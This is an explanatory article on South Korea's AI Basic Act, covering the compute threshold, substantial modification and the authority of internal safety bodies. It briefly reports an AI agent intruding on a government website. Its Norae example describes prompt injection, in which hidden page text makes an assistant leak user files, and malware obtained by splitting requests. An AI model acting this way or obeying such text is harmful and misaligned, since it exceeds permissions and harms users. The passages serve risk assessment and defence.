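# How Korea's AI Basic Act Shapes Safety Governance Inside AI Developers

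## What is the AI Basic Act, and what would it mean for a safety body to have formal authority?

South Korea's AI Basic Act, formally the Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust, is a national law that promotes the country's AI industry and imposes safety and transparency duties on firms that develop AI or build services on it. Article 1 gives the Act two aims: to protect human rights and dignity, and to strengthen national competitiveness (English translation by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University). More of the Act is devoted to competitiveness. The current text, as listed by the Ministry of Science and ICT (2026), which administers and enforces the Act, has seventeen articles on developing AI technology and industry and six, Articles 31 to 36, on how firms must conduct themselves.

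Those six articles matter most to the people inside an AI company whose job is to assess whether a system is safe enough to release. The term "internal safety body" covers a committee, a team or a single officer with this job. A law can increase their power over what the company does or leave it unchanged.

### How the Act came about

The National Assembly passed the Act on 26 December 2024. Of the 264 members present, 260 voted for it, one voted against and three abstained (이, 2026, *AI기본법 연구반, 조문화 착수…제도개선 속도낸다*). The Ministry of Science and ICT's announcement (2024) put new national AI bodies and support for industry ahead of the provisions on trust. The government promulgated the Act on 21 January 2025, which is why some English sources, including CSET's, say it passed that month. The Act took effect on 22 January 2026.

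The ministry used part of that year to write the Enforcement Decree (the Decree), which supplies details that the Act leaves open. The public had 40 days, until 22 December 2025, to comment on a draft, according to Asia Business Daily's *Enforcement Decree of AI Basic Act Open for Public Comment Until*. The Decree came into force on the same day as the Act.

By then the National Assembly had amended the law. It passed the changes on 30 December 2025, and the government promulgated them on 20 January 2026, two days before the Act took effect. According to Shin & Kim's *AI 산업 육성 강화를 위한 AI기본법 시행령 개정안 입법예고* (2026), a briefing from a Korean law firm, changes that needed no further rules, such as a reorganisation of the national AI strategy council, applied from 22 January. The rest had to wait for an amended Decree and applied from 21 July 2026. These later changes cover public procurement of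 AI, research institutes, venture funding and help for people who have trouble using or affording AI. None of the changes listed in the briefing alters what a firm must do about the safety of its own systems.

The Act had been in force for six months when the July 2026 amendments arrived, as 이데일리's *AI기본법 시행 반년…‘세계 두 번째’ 타이틀 뒤 남은 과제는* (2026) correctly reports. 新浪网's *韩国实施全球首部《AI基本法》！生成式AI透明度、水印等迎来新规* (2026), a Chinese news page, mistakenly says the whole Act came into force on 22 July 2026.

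The ministry set up a study group of about 50 people in March 2026 to propose further improvements to the Act, and a smaller group began turning the proposals into draft articles in September. Legislators had already filed nine amendment bills between 22 June and 3 August, according to *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건* (안, 2026). The government also wants the Act to guide other legislation. In November, Ha Jung-woo, vice-chair of the national AI strategy council, promised a common direction centred on the Act for ministries to follow when they write or amend their own laws, according to *하정우 부위원장 “AI기본법 중심으로 부처별 입법 일관성 강화* (조, 2026).

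### Which rules bind

The rules come in four layers, so a firm that reads only the Act will miss most of the detail. The Act is at the top. The Decree, a presidential order, comes second and binds firms on the matters the Act delegates to it. The ministry's notices come third and can also bind firms when the Act delegates a matter to them. Guidelines come last and are not binding.

All four instruments deal with the safety duty in Article 32, which applies to the most compute-intensive models. The Act obliges certain firms to manage risk. The Decree sets which models count, partly by a threshold of 10^26 training operations. Article 32(3) leaves the method of compliance to a notice. On 22 January 2026, the ministry released a guideline on the same duty (the Safety Guideline). Digital Policy Alert's *Ministry of Science and Information and Communication Technology adopted guidelines*, an entry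 in a database of digital regulation, summarises what it covers: who falls under the duty, how to find and reduce risks, how to escalate an incident inside the firm and report it outside, and how to submit the results. The guideline is a reference document, so departing from it does not by itself break the law.

When a safety officer wants to delay a launch, colleagues will find it hard to dismiss an article of the Act or the Decree, but they can treat a guideline as advice.

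The layers are not always consistent. The ministry's labelling guidance lets a firm mark AI-generated content with an invisible watermark if it also tells users at least once, in text or by voice, that AI made the content. The Act does not distinguish between visible and invisible marks, and a lawyer quoted in *AI기본법 곳곳 '해석 공백'…워터마크·고영향AI 혼선 여전* (조, 2026) blamed the mismatch for confusion among firms. In the same article, Seon Ji-won, a law professor at Hanyang University, objected to leaving important criteria to a notice. Seon's example was the phrase "significant impact", which helps determine whether an AI system counts as high-impact. Seon argued that such criteria belong in the Act or a binding decree, where firms can better predict how they will be applied.

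The notice is the least settled layer of the rules under Article 32. The ministry published a draft in 2026 (the Safety Notice) that would make much of the method of compliance binding, including a 24-hour deadline for the first report of a safety incident. It was still a draft on 24 August 2026, when BSA (2026), a lobby group whose members include Microsoft, OpenAI and Amazon Web Services, sent the ministry comments asking it to wait. BSA expected the study group to reconsider the compute threshold, whether the duty attaches to models or to whole systems, and who must comply with it. Firms might therefore build procedures for the notice and then have to rebuild them. BSA's members would gain from a delay, so its request deserves somewhat less weight. Its complaint that the draft does not explain how the notice fits with the existing guideline is more useful, since any firm trying to comply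 would face the same problem.

It is unconfirmed whether the ministry has adopted the Safety Notice since August, or in what form. NewsTomato's *AI기본법 2막…규제 넘어 K-AI 생태계 키운다* (2026) reported that some notices under the Act took effect on 21 July, but the Safety Notice cannot have been among them if it was still a draft a month later. *프런티어 AI, 규제 틀 안으로…안전관리 의무화 확산* (김, 2026), a mid-November article on the Article 32 duty, relies on the Act and the Decree and mentions no notice. This is weak evidence that the notice had not been adopted, since a short news article could easily leave it out. It is safest to treat the notice's terms as proposals that may have changed.

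### Who has duties, and what they are

The Act regulates two kinds of AI operators. A developer develops AI and provides it to others. An AI-using operator, often called a "deployer" in English texts, offers products or services built on AI that it obtained from a developer. If a software company trains a model to judge credit risk and a lender runs its loan-screening service on that model, the software company is a developer and the lender is an AI-using operator. People who only receive an AI product or service are users, and the Act puts no duties on them.

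If the lender builds the model itself, the answer is less clear. Shin & Kim's *AI Basic Act Update* (2026) classes a similar firm, which develops generative AI and provides loan screening, as both a developer and an AI-using operator. But both definitions depend on the word "provide". Kang Ji-won, a lawyer at the firm Bae, Kim & Lee, pointed out at a seminar in November 2026 that a lender could argue that it provides loans and only uses the AI internally, so it is neither kind of operator. On that reading, applicants might never learn that AI had assessed them, and so might not know there was anything to contest. Kang proposed rewording the Act to rule out this reading, and did not claim that in-house AI is exempt (김, 2026, *어디까지 고영향 AI인가…AI기본법 적용 현장서 혼선*). Until the Act is reworded, a safety team at such a lender may find colleagues disputing that the firm has any duties under it.

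An AI operator can owe up to three sets of duties, and it must meet every set that applies to its product. The transparency duty in Article 31 requires firms to tell users in advance that a product runs on generative or high-impact AI, and to label what generative AI produces. The safety duty in Article 32 covers high-performance AI, meaning models above the compute threshold that also meet two further conditions. Firms must find, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life, set up a way to monitor and handle safety incidents, and send the results to the minister. Articles 33 to 35 cover high-impact AI, meaning AI in a listed field such as hiring, lending or health care that may seriously affect life, safety or basic rights. A firm must check beforehand whether its AI falls into this category and, if it does, must manage the risks, be able to explain the system, protect users and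 keep a human in charge.

Large foreign operators without a Korean office must also appoint a domestic representative. The maximum fine under the Act is 30 million won, and the ministry has announced a grace period of at least a year during which it will generally not impose fines.

### Five tests of formal authority

All of these duties fall on the firm, which is a separate matter from who inside the firm does the work and whether those people can stop anything.

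Formal authority is power fixed in law or in written company rules, such as the right to approve, delay or stop a release. Influence is different because it can disappear without any change in the rules. A head of safety may get her way for years because the chief executive trusts her, then lose every argument once that chief executive leaves.

The Act does not define an internal safety body's authority. The five tests below are a way of reading the Act and companies' own documents for evidence of that authority.

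1. A rule requires the body to exist. The rule can be a law or the company's own charter, but a law is sturdier, since a board can rewrite a charter at its next meeting. Shin & Kim advise clients to designate an organisation responsible for AI and to set out its role in internal regulations. A firm that took the advice would pass this test by its own choice, and could later change its mind.

2. The body is independent of the teams that build and sell the product. A reviewer whose boss runs the product line, or whose bonus depends on the launch date, has a reason to find that all is well.

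3. It has a right to information. It can demand test results, incident records and plans without asking the permission of the team under review, and it can do so early. Kang made a related point about timing at the November seminar: a legal check just before launch is not enough, and firms should examine risk from the planning stage onwards. By launch week the expensive decisions are behind them.

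4. It can approve, delay or stop a release.

5. It reports to the chief executive or the board. Otherwise a manager in between can soften a warning or sit on it. Lawyers quoted by 이 (2026), in *AI 사고, 집단소송으로 번질 수도…CEO가 직접 챙겨야*, want chief executives to lead the management of AI risk themselves, because an accident could end in large damages claims. That is advice about where responsibility should sit, and a firm could follow it without giving a safety committee any new power.

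Two imaginary committees show how the tests work. Each belongs to a lender about to release a new credit-scoring model, and each finds that its model rejects older applicants at a rate nobody can explain.

The first lender's committee was set up by a memo from the chief executive, and three of its five members come from the product team. It reviews slides that the product team prepares and gives an opinion. It advises a two-month delay, but the head of product reads the advice and launches on Monday anyway. This breaks no rule because the committee is only advisory. The committee passes the test on reporting if its chair briefs the chief executive, but it fails or nearly fails the other tests.

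At the second lender, the board has adopted a charter that requires the committee's written approval before any credit model goes live. The committee's members work outside the product line and can call for any test result they want. If they refuse approval, the head of product can appeal to the board, which can overrule them only in writing and with reasons. The board's power to overrule limits the committee's veto, but the model stays offline until the board acts, and if it later does harm, there is a written record of who decided to go ahead.

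The two committees differ most in the power to stop a release, but that power is of little use without the others. A committee that has a veto but sees only the product team's slides will approve nearly everything, because it will rarely find a reason to refuse. An advisory committee can sometimes influence management too. The lawyers who want chief executives in charge also urge firms to keep records that prove they met their duties, and a written warning that management ignored would presumably look bad in a lawsuit. Managers who know this may listen, but the committee's influence will then depend on how likely they think a lawsuit is.

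A law can add to formal authority directly, by requiring a firm to have a safety body and giving that body a say over releases. It can also work indirectly. If a firm must report to the minister how it assessed and reduced its risks, whoever writes the report has a good reason to insist on seeing the test results, even where the law mentions no committee.

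## Which models and firms does the safety duty for high-compute AI cover?

Article 32 applies only to AI that meets all three conditions in the Decree, as 김 reported in November 2026. Training it must have taken at least 10^26 arithmetic operations in total, it must use state-of-the-art technology, and it must carry a risk of broad and serious effects on people's lives, physical safety or basic rights. If a safety officer cites Article 32 to slow a launch, a colleague who wants to launch on time therefore needs to show only that the system fails one of these conditions.

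### What the conditions require

A firm can check the compute condition with arithmetic, but the others take judgement, and firms have had little guidance on them. In July, almost six months after the Act took effect, *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (Lee, 2026), a paper for the Stimson Center think tank in Washington, still described the standard for high-performance AI as unclear.

Whether a model is "state of the art" depends on what other developers have built. A model can be among the best in the world at release and ordinary two years later, while millions of people still use it. BSA's *「인공지능 안전성 확보 의무 이행방법에 관한 고시」 제정안에 관한 의견서* (2026), the lobby group's August comments on the draft Safety Notice, describes the state-of-the-art condition as covering AI "built and operated" with the most advanced technology. The word "operated" suggests that a firm has to keep checking after release whether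 its model meets the condition. If so, an ageing model could fall outside the duty without becoming any safer.

The risk condition refers to basic rights, which in Korea include far more than life and bodily safety. BSA points out that Articles 10 to 37 of the constitution also protect equality, choice of occupation, privacy, free expression and property. Almost any popular chatbot could affect one of these rights, so the words "broad and serious" are the main limit on which models meet the condition.

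This condition is also somewhat circular, because a firm learns how serious a model's risks are by assessing them, and that assessment is part of the duty the condition triggers. A firm that never examines its model closely could honestly believe that the model poses no serious risk and that Article 32 does not apply. A sensible solution is for the safety team to do at least a preliminary assessment of any model above the compute threshold before anyone decides that the duty does not apply.

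The International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*, a US government guide for exporters, describes the risk condition as a potential broad impact on fundamental rights and omits life and physical safety. An exporter relying on it might overlook a model whose main danger is physical. The guide correctly separates the Article 32 duty from the duties on high-impact AI, though one product can involve both. If a bank screened loans with a model that met the three conditions, the model's developer would have duties under Article 32, and the loan-screening service could separately count as high-impact AI.

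### A total, not a speed

The threshold of 10^26 operations is a cumulative total, but several English accounts of the Act wrongly describe it as operations "per second". Lee does so and adds a footnote defining FLOPs as a measure of computer speed. Eichen makes the same mistake in an otherwise careful guide for the privacy association IAPP, just after correctly calling the figure cumulative.

The abbreviations are easy to confuse. "FLOP" stands for floating-point operation, a single piece of arithmetic such as a multiplication, and "FLOPs" is the plural. "FLOPS", with a capital S, usually means floating-point operations per second. The threshold is a total rather than a rate, since the Korean term used for it, 누적 연산량, means a cumulative amount of computation.

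A computer that performs 10^18 operations per second would take 10^8 seconds, a little over three years, to reach 10^26 operations. A hundred such computers working together would take about eleven and a half days. Both training runs reach the threshold because it counts total operations. If the threshold were a speed, a developer could avoid it by training the same model on slower hardware. A threshold of 10^26 operations per second would also cover no developer, since reaching it would take 100 million of these computers.

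The ministry's threshold follows a US national security memorandum, according to *OpenAI and Google Must Appoint Local Representatives*, The Asia Business Daily's report on a ministry briefing in September 2025. It is ten times the European Union's threshold of 10^25, so some models that the EU singles out for extra scrutiny will fall below it.

### Which operations count

Article 3(2) of the draft Safety Notice would count every training-related operation towards a model's cumulative compute, expressly including data preprocessing and fine-tuning. Developers preprocess data before the training run, for example by filtering or rewriting it. They fine-tune a model afterwards by training it further, usually on a smaller and more specialised set of data.

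The draft allows a firm to exclude computation that did not materially contribute to a real improvement in the model's performance. BSA objects that the draft does not define a material contribution. Its definition could decide whether the duty covers a developer near the threshold. For example, a firm could spend 9 × 10^25 operations on its main training run, 5 × 10^24 on preparing data and 8 × 10^24 on fine-tuning, for a total of 1.03 × 10^26, just over the threshold. If its engineers decide that half of the fine-tuning made no real difference and exclude it, the total falls to 9.9 × 10^25 and the duty no longer applies.

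A run that crashed and left nothing usable clearly did not improve performance. Safety training is harder to classify. A developer may use a great deal of compute to teach a model to refuse dangerous requests, and the model may score slightly worse on ordinary tests as a result. If "performance" means test scores, the firm could argue for excluding the training that made the model safer. That would be an odd result, but the wording BSA quotes does not clearly prevent it.

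In practice, the engineers who ran the training will have the records needed for this calculation. A safety body that cannot see those records has to accept the engineers' answer on whether the law applies.

### Estimating a model's compute

Outsiders can make a rough estimate from two numbers: the model's active parameters and its training tokens. Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and tokens are the small pieces of text, often parts of words, on which it trains. The usual rule of thumb is:

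compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

The 6 is roughly the number of operations per parameter that training takes for each token. The model first makes a prediction, which takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. The training program then calculates how to change each parameter to improve the prediction, which takes about four more.

Many large models use only a fraction of their parameters for any one token. This design is called a mixture of experts, and the parameters in use are the active ones. They are the ones to put in the formula. Take a model with 30 billion active parameters, trained on 10 trillion tokens:

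6 × (30 × 10^9) × (10 × 10^12) = 1.8 × 10^24

That is about one fifty-sixth of the threshold. If the model had 500 billion total parameters and someone used that figure by mistake, the estimate would be 3 × 10^25, almost 17 times too high but still below the threshold.

The combinations below are invented, but they show how far a developer would have to go.

| Active parameters | Training tokens | Estimated compute | Share of the threshold |
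|---|---|---|---|
| 30 billion | 10 trillion | 1.8 × 10^24 | 1.8% |
| 30 billion | 40 trillion | 7.2 × 10^24 | 7.2% |
| 100 billion | 20 trillion | 1.2 × 10^25 | 12% |
| 500 billion | 40 trillion | 1.2 × 10^26 | 120% |

The formula covers the main training run but not data preparation. It can also miss much of the later training, especially reinforcement learning, in which a model produces many answers and learns from their scores. Its result is therefore closer to a minimum than a total under the draft notice's way of counting. The missing computation could push a model at 80 or 90 per cent of the threshold over it. It hardly matters for the 30-billion-parameter model, which would reach the threshold only if the missing computation were about 55 times as large as the main run.

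### Has any model crossed the line?

At the briefing in September 2025, the ministry said that no Korean or foreign model had reached 10^26 operations but that it expected some to do so soon, according to The Asia Business Daily. When the Act took effect in January 2026, the government still believed that no model in Korea or abroad met the criteria, according to *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world* (Jie, 2026), so by the government's assessment Article 32 applied to no one at first.

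Foreign developers cannot safely rely on the government's January statement when planning at the end of 2026. Leading foreign models use state-of-the-art technology, and it would be difficult to maintain that none of them carries a risk of broad and serious harm, so the government's belief must rest mostly on compute. But leading foreign developers often don't disclose their parameter and token counts, and Jie's article gives no calculation to support the claim. The statement is also more than ten months old, and the ministry had expected models to cross the line soon. The status of particular foreign models remains unconfirmed, but their developers know their own compute totals.

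Korean models are probably well below the threshold, partly because it is so high. SPRi, a Korean institute for software policy, based a 2025 count of very large models on a database kept by the research group Epoch AI. That database starts at about 10^23 operations, roughly the scale of OpenAI's GPT-3, and the Korean threshold is a thousand times higher. The 30-billion-parameter model in the example above would count as very large by SPRi's measure but would need 56 times as much compute to reach the threshold.

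The most likely Korean candidates come from the government's national foundation model project, which supports the development of frontier models with Korean technology. *New AI policy chief warns of export control risks* (Nam, 2026) reports that in August, Ha Jung-woo of the national AI strategy council called for a review of whether the project was still viable and how Korea could "narrow the gap with frontier models". A project that is struggling to catch up is unlikely to have passed a compute threshold that the government thought in January no foreign developer had reached. This is an inference from the project's reported position, and a developer can use a lot of compute and still get a mediocre model, so a compute calculation for each model would be better evidence.

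If the inference is right, Article 32 currently gives safety teams at Korean developers little direct leverage. A team could still use it to prepare, because a developer planning a much larger model would know well in advance that the duty would apply.

### Who is responsible when a firm changes someone else's model?

The Article 32 duty normally falls on the developer that trained the model. A company that builds a customer-service chatbot on another firm's model is an AI-using operator and does not have this duty, but it can become responsible if it substantially modifies the AI.

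Eichen lists examples from the ministry's guidance: retraining at least a third of the model's parameters (the article prints "retaining", evidently a typo), fine-tuning that changes the system's purpose or level of risk, changing its architecture, combining it with high-impact AI, and moving it into a setting that expands its use.

The one-third test counts the parameters changed, which can be a poor guide to how much a model has changed. Ordinary full fine-tuning can adjust every parameter, even if the new data consist of a few thousand customer-service conversations and each parameter barely moves. Read literally, the example would treat this as a substantial modification. Other methods leave the original parameters alone and train a small add-on, which may be less than one per cent of the model's size. Such an add-on could undo much of a model's safety training while staying far below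 the one-third threshold. It would count as a substantial modification under the example about changes in risk, which is the better test, though a firm can't settle it by counting parameters.

The draft Safety Notice takes a narrower approach. It would place the entire Article 32 duty on an operator that brings AI within the duty's scope by substantially modifying it. The draft does not define "substantial modification", just as it does not define "material contribution". BSA wants a definition of substantial modification because many software companies routinely fine-tune and adapt models and need to know when this makes them responsible.

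Ordinary fine-tuning will probably seldom push a model over the compute threshold of 10^26 operations. Fine-tuning a model with 200 billion active parameters on 10 billion tokens takes about 1.2 × 10^22 operations, roughly one eight-thousandth of the threshold, so the original model would already have to be just below it. A more plausible danger is that a firm takes a model already above the threshold, whose developer had judged its risks to be limited, and adapts it for work where mistakes can kill people. The compute total would hardly change, but the model might then meet the risk condition.

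BSA's stronger objection concerns the duties a firm takes on when it fine-tunes another firm's model. Article 32 requires a responsible firm to manage risk over the system's whole life, including the original training. But the firm doing the fine-tuning usually can't see the training data, the full test results or the known weaknesses. It could have to document decisions it didn't make and can't check, while the original developer would have no duty because its model was not covered on its own. BSA proposes that the modifying firm be responsible only for the risks its own changes create.

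This is a fair complaint, but BSA also asks the ministry not to hold original developers automatically responsible for risks that arise from later changes, a request that suits its larger members. Some harms result from the actions of both the original developer and the firm that modifies its model. Suppose a model has learned how to write damaging malware and its developer has trained it to refuse. A customer fine-tunes it to be more obliging and weakens the refusals without noticing. The customer caused the change, but only the developer knew the model could write the malware. If each firm answers only for its own part, neither has much reason to check how the two parts interact. Requiring the original developer to share its test results with firms that modify the model would address this better than dividing the blame.

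Until the rules are clearer, a safety team at a company that adapts models would be wise to ask for those results before the company signs a contract, because the company will have much less bargaining power once its product depends on the supplier.

### Models or systems?

It is also unclear whether the duty applies to models or to systems. A model is the trained component, while a system combines one or more models with other software to do a job, such as translating documents. BSA notes that a single language model may be part of hundreds of systems. It argues that the ministry should apply Article 32 only to models, because training compute is a property of models.

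The argument is a practical one, because if every system built on a covered model needed its own assessment, developers could spend much of their time writing near-identical documents about the same model. BSA's position would also spare many of its members this work, since they sell business software and may build it on other firms' models.

But some of the worst risks appear only in a complete system. A model that can only write text cannot break into a website by itself, but it might if given a browser, login details and permission to run programs. This seems to have happened already. 김 reports that OpenAI told the Australian government in September that an AI agent had intruded on a government website. An assessment of the model alone could miss dangers that come from its tools and permissions. One workable answer would be to use the model's compute to decide who is covered, and then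 require the developer to assess the model together with the tools it supplies. Other firms would be responsible for risks from the tools they add.

### Is compute a good test of risk?

ITIF's *One Law Sets South Korea’s AI Policy*, a report by a Washington think tank that generally favours lighter regulation of technology, argues that Korea should drop the compute criterion. It argues that compute measures the resources that went into a model rather than what people do with it, and cites Stanford researchers who found compute a poor guide to a model's abilities and risks. The report also argues that different kinds of AI need very different amounts of compute, so a threshold suited to language models might miss a powerful vision model, while a lower one would cover many harmless systems. It adds that small adjustments can greatly increase a model's impact with little extra compute, and that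 any fixed threshold goes out of date as chips and training methods improve.

ITIF wrote before the Decree was final, and its worry about catching harmless systems is less serious under the three-part test, because the other two conditions can exempt a harmless model that used a great deal of compute. But the test cannot cover a dangerous model that falls below the compute threshold. A model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations stays outside Article 32 however dangerous it is. The objection about efficiency is therefore the most damaging one, and it gets stronger with time. If better methods halve the compute needed for a given ability every year, an ability that takes 10^26 operations today would take 1.25 × 10^25 in three years, and models with that ability would be well below the threshold.

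The strongest argument for using compute is that developers can measure it easily and early. A developer has to plan a large training run months ahead to secure the chips, so it can tell before training begins whether the model is likely to exceed the threshold. The safety team then has time to prepare tests and debate release conditions while the plans can still change. A start-up whose largest model used a hundredth of the threshold compute can rule itself out with a simple calculation, without legal advice. The threshold only has to identify a small group of models that deserve a closer look, which doesn't require compute to predict risk precisely.

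If the compute threshold worked as a filter of this kind, a developer that crossed it would have to investigate how dangerous its model was. Under the Decree, however, a developer above the threshold can still argue that its model does not meet the risk condition and that it therefore owes no assessment under Article 32. Korea's rule thus has the main weakness of a compute threshold, missing dangerous smaller models, without the full benefit of a clear trigger for larger ones.

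ITIF would instead have Korea's AI Safety Institute test models after release, track their failures in fields such as health care and finance, and publish the results. This could reveal problems that laboratory tests would miss. The findings would come too late to help a safety team stop a particular launch, but they might give the team a stronger case at the next one. The two approaches would work better together. Developers above the compute threshold would have to investigate before release, and the institute would look for dangerous models below it.

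Besides compute, the EU considers a model's abilities and reach, and some US states consider the developer's size, according to 김. In Korea, the ministry's study group is expected to review the compute threshold. On 3 August, ten legislators led by Kim Sung-won of the People Power Party proposed a bill that would let the state designate models that could seriously threaten national security or public safety, 안 reported. Its sponsors consider the present law inadequate for high-risk models, although Article 32 already deals with frontier AI. Under the bill, the state could designate a dangerous model of any size. But a developer could not predict whether the state would designate its model, so its safety team might lose the early warning that a compute threshold provides.

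## What must a covered developer do to find, assess and reduce risk?

Article 32 only outlines the developer's duties, as the summary by the legal guide publisher Chambers shows. The article leaves the method to the Safety Notice, which may still be a draft, so the fullest instructions are in the non-binding Safety Guideline.

The example of Norae, an invented developer in Seoul, shows what those instructions involve. Norae has just finished training a large language model and plans to launch it on 15 July as an assistant that can browse the web, read a user's files and run programs.

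### Deciding that the model is covered

Norae first needs a compute total. Under the September 2025 draft of the Safety Guideline, a developer could use a theoretical estimate, an empirical or statistical estimate, or its hardware logs, according to *South Korean Ministry of Science and ICT Issues Package of Regulations*, a summary by the American law firm Baker Botts.

These methods can disagree. Norae's model has 400 billion active parameters and trained on 40 trillion tokens, so the usual formula puts it just under the threshold:

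6 × (400 × 10^9) × (40 × 10^12) = 9.6 × 10^25

The logs show that 20,000 chips ran for 150 days. Each can perform 10^15 operations per second and averaged 40 per cent of that, which puts the model just over:

20,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × (150 × 86,400 seconds) ≈ 1.04 × 10^26

The logs include work that the formula leaves out, such as fine-tuning and restarts after crashes. Norae might be able to exclude some of this work under the draft Safety Notice, but a firm this close to the threshold would be wise to treat the model as covered. On 1 June, Norae decides that its model meets all three conditions.

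The date matters because, according to Eichen, the first filing is due within three months of determining whether the AI meets the criteria. The firm apparently makes that determination itself, so it could leave the question open for half a year and argue that the three months have not begun.

In its December 2025 comments on the draft Decree, BSA asked for a simple review procedure that would let a developer submit evidence, test results and technical documents to show that its model poses no risk of broad and serious harm. BSA wanted to spare firms unnecessary work. Another benefit, which BSA didn't stress, is that a firm claiming to be outside Article 32 would have to show the ministry its reasons.

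The duty covers the whole lifecycle, starting with design and data collection, but a model's total compute passes 10^26 only late in training. By 1 June, Norae's decisions about training data are many months old. If nobody recorded the reasons, the assessors will have to reconstruct them from emails and memory. It would be much easier to start keeping records when the firm reserves the chips.

### Finding the risks

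The Safety Guideline covers "reasonably foreseeable" risks, according to Digital Policy Alert. Norae's assessors therefore don't have to anticipate every possible risk, but they can hardly ignore one that other developers have already described in public. Eichen lists the kinds of risk they should look for: systemic risks, errors, bias, security vulnerabilities and potential for misuse. They should draw on research, past incidents and red-team tests, in which people try to make the model fail.

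The assessors start with published research and learn that AI assistants sometimes obey instructions hidden in web pages. They also find a past incident in which, according to OpenAI, an AI agent intruded on an Australian government website. This gives them a reason to check whether Norae's model stays within its permissions.

The red team then builds a fake restaurant page with an invisible line of text telling the assistant to send the user's files to a stranger. The assistant does so in 2 per cent of attempts. The team also gets the model to write damaging malware by splitting the request into harmless-looking pieces. It also finds that the model sometimes gives the wrong dose for a common drug.

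The draft Safety Notice defines risk as a combination of how likely someone is to suffer harm to life, "body" or basic rights and how serious that harm could be, according to the translation in BSA's *Recommendations on Draft Notice to Implement Article 32 of AI Basic Act* (2026). The Korean version of the same comments opens the definition with "인공지능 수명주기 전반에 걸쳐" ("throughout the AI lifecycle"), which the English version omits. The leaked files count as a risk under this definition even if nobody is physically hurt, because privacy is a basic right.

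A chatbot that deepens a lonely user's depression is a harder case. BSA complains that it's unclear whether an infringement of the "body" requires physical harm. The Korean phrase BSA quotes, "신체의 안전", means bodily safety, which suggests physical harm but doesn't settle the question. Norae should probably list the risk anyway, since the assessors can still rate it low.

BSA also warns that the draft gives firms a reason to list and assess fewer risks, because they must report safety incidents, which include any case in which a risk materialises because of a malfunction or similar cause. BSA is arguing for fewer reports, which suits its members, and leaving a risk off the list would not remove the duty to report such an incident, because the draft defines risk by the harm to people, whether or not the firm listed it. But a firm is less likely to watch for a risk it never listed, which is one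 reason not to give control of the list to anyone who would rather not file reports.

### Scoring the risks

The next step is to judge how bad each risk is. Eichen lists five factors (severity, materiality, likelihood, frequency and manageability) but gives no formula for combining them.

Likelihood and frequency are easy to mix up, but a harm that is very unlikely on any one occasion can still happen every day. Suppose Norae expects users to give the assistant 5 million tasks a day, and one task in 10,000 leads to a page with hidden instructions. That is 500 dangerous pages a day. If the assistant obeys the hidden instructions 2 per cent of the time, it will leak someone's files ten times a day, even though the chance for any single task is two in a million.

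Manageability presumably means how well the firm can contain the harm once it starts. Norae can stop the leaks within minutes by switching off web browsing. If it had published the model's parameters for download, it could do much less about the malware, because it couldn't recall the copies. So the same weakness can deserve a different rating depending on how the firm releases the model.

Many organisations turn such judgements into scores from 1 to 5 and multiply severity by likelihood. With invented scores, Norae's list might look like this:

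| Risk | Severity | Likelihood | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden instructions leak a user's files | 3 | 5 | 15 |
| Wrong drug doses | 4 | 3 | 12 |
| Help with damaging malware | 5 | 1 | 5 |

The malware ranks last, though it is the only one of the three risks that could shut down a hospital. If Norae instead treats every risk with a severity of 5 as high, the malware joins the risks at the top of the list. Both methods use severity and likelihood, and neither obviously departs from the factors Eichen lists.

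This choice affects who approves the response to a risk, because higher risk levels require stricter approval. A product team that writes the scoring rules could keep most risks away from senior management without disputing any test results. The assessors should therefore control the scoring rules as well as the scores, and set the rules before the results come in.

### Who does the assessment

According to Eichen, risk assessments must be multidisciplinary, and the group that performs them must be independent of the firm's development, business and marketing teams. This independence is the organisational requirement that matters most to an internal safety body.

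Norae's three risks show why several disciplines are useful. A security engineer can assess the hidden instructions but may not know which dosing errors would kill a patient. A pharmacist would know, and a privacy lawyer can judge how serious it is to leak a tenant's lease or a patient's test results. Norae also wants a statistician for the repeated tests.

Independence is harder to arrange. Norae puts its assessors under the general counsel, outside the three departments that Eichen names. If the general counsel's bonus depends on a July launch, though, the assessors' boss has the same interest in launching on time as the head of product. Eichen's summary doesn't cover who hires the assessors, sets their pay or can disband the group, so a firm could follow it as written and still have assessors who are afraid to give a high rating.

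On a plain reading, a safety research team inside the development division would not qualify, even if its members know the model better than anyone else at the firm. They can still design tests and explain the results, as long as someone outside the division decides how serious the results are. A small developer may have hardly anyone outside development with the right skills, and would then have to hire people or pay outside experts. Eichen mentions outside expertise only for the team that handles incidents, but does not rule it out for assessment.

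Separation can also leave the assessors uninformed. They need the training records, unreleased versions of the model and time with engineers who are busy preparing a launch. Eichen describes no right to any of these. Without one, Norae's group could be independent but have to rely on slides. A simple remedy is to give the assessors their own access to the model, so they can run tests without asking, and to name an engineer who must answer their questions within a set number of days.

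The assessments should be in writing and updated every quarter for as long as the duty applies, so a one-off committee is impractical. A permanent group has time to learn how the product changes and to notice when a risk it once called low no longer is. The written record also makes it harder for a manager to claim later that nobody raised the problem.

It is unclear whether using independent assessors will become a binding requirement. Baker Botts reports that the 2025 draft of the Safety Notice covered assessment in detail, but the firm doesn't mention independent assessors. BSA doesn't discuss them either in its comments on the 2026 draft, though it objects to other burdens at length. The ministry may have left independence to the guideline, or BSA's members may not object to it.

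### Reducing the risks and approving the plan

Norae now has to decide which risks to address first. Eichen describes a process that ranks risks by severity and likelihood and develops measures to reduce each one. This ranking omits the other three assessment factors, so a risk that would be nearly impossible to contain could rank low if it seemed unlikely, unless Norae chose to also weigh manageability.

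For the hidden instructions, Norae's engineers propose a filter that scans web pages before the assistant reads them, and a rule that the assistant must ask the user before sending a file to anyone. For the malware, they propose more safety training and a monitor that looks at whole conversations instead of single requests. For the drug doses, they want the assistant to quote an official source or decline to answer.

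The firm then has to approve these plans through a structured process, with stricter requirements for higher risks. Eichen doesn't specify risk levels or job titles, but Norae might let an engineering manager approve plans for low risks, require the head of risk to approve those for medium risks, and send high risks to the chief executive. If the independent assessors rated the malware risk as high, the chief executive would have to review it even if the head of product saw no need. This gives the assessors some power, as long as nobody else can lower their rating.

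Eichen's account applies the independence requirement to the people who assess risk but does not extend it to the people who approve the plans. Norae could have an excellent independent group rate a risk as high and then let the executive responsible for sales approve a weak response. The approval also concerns the plan for reducing the risk, not the decision to release the model, so a chief executive could approve a plan to install the filter by October and still launch in July.

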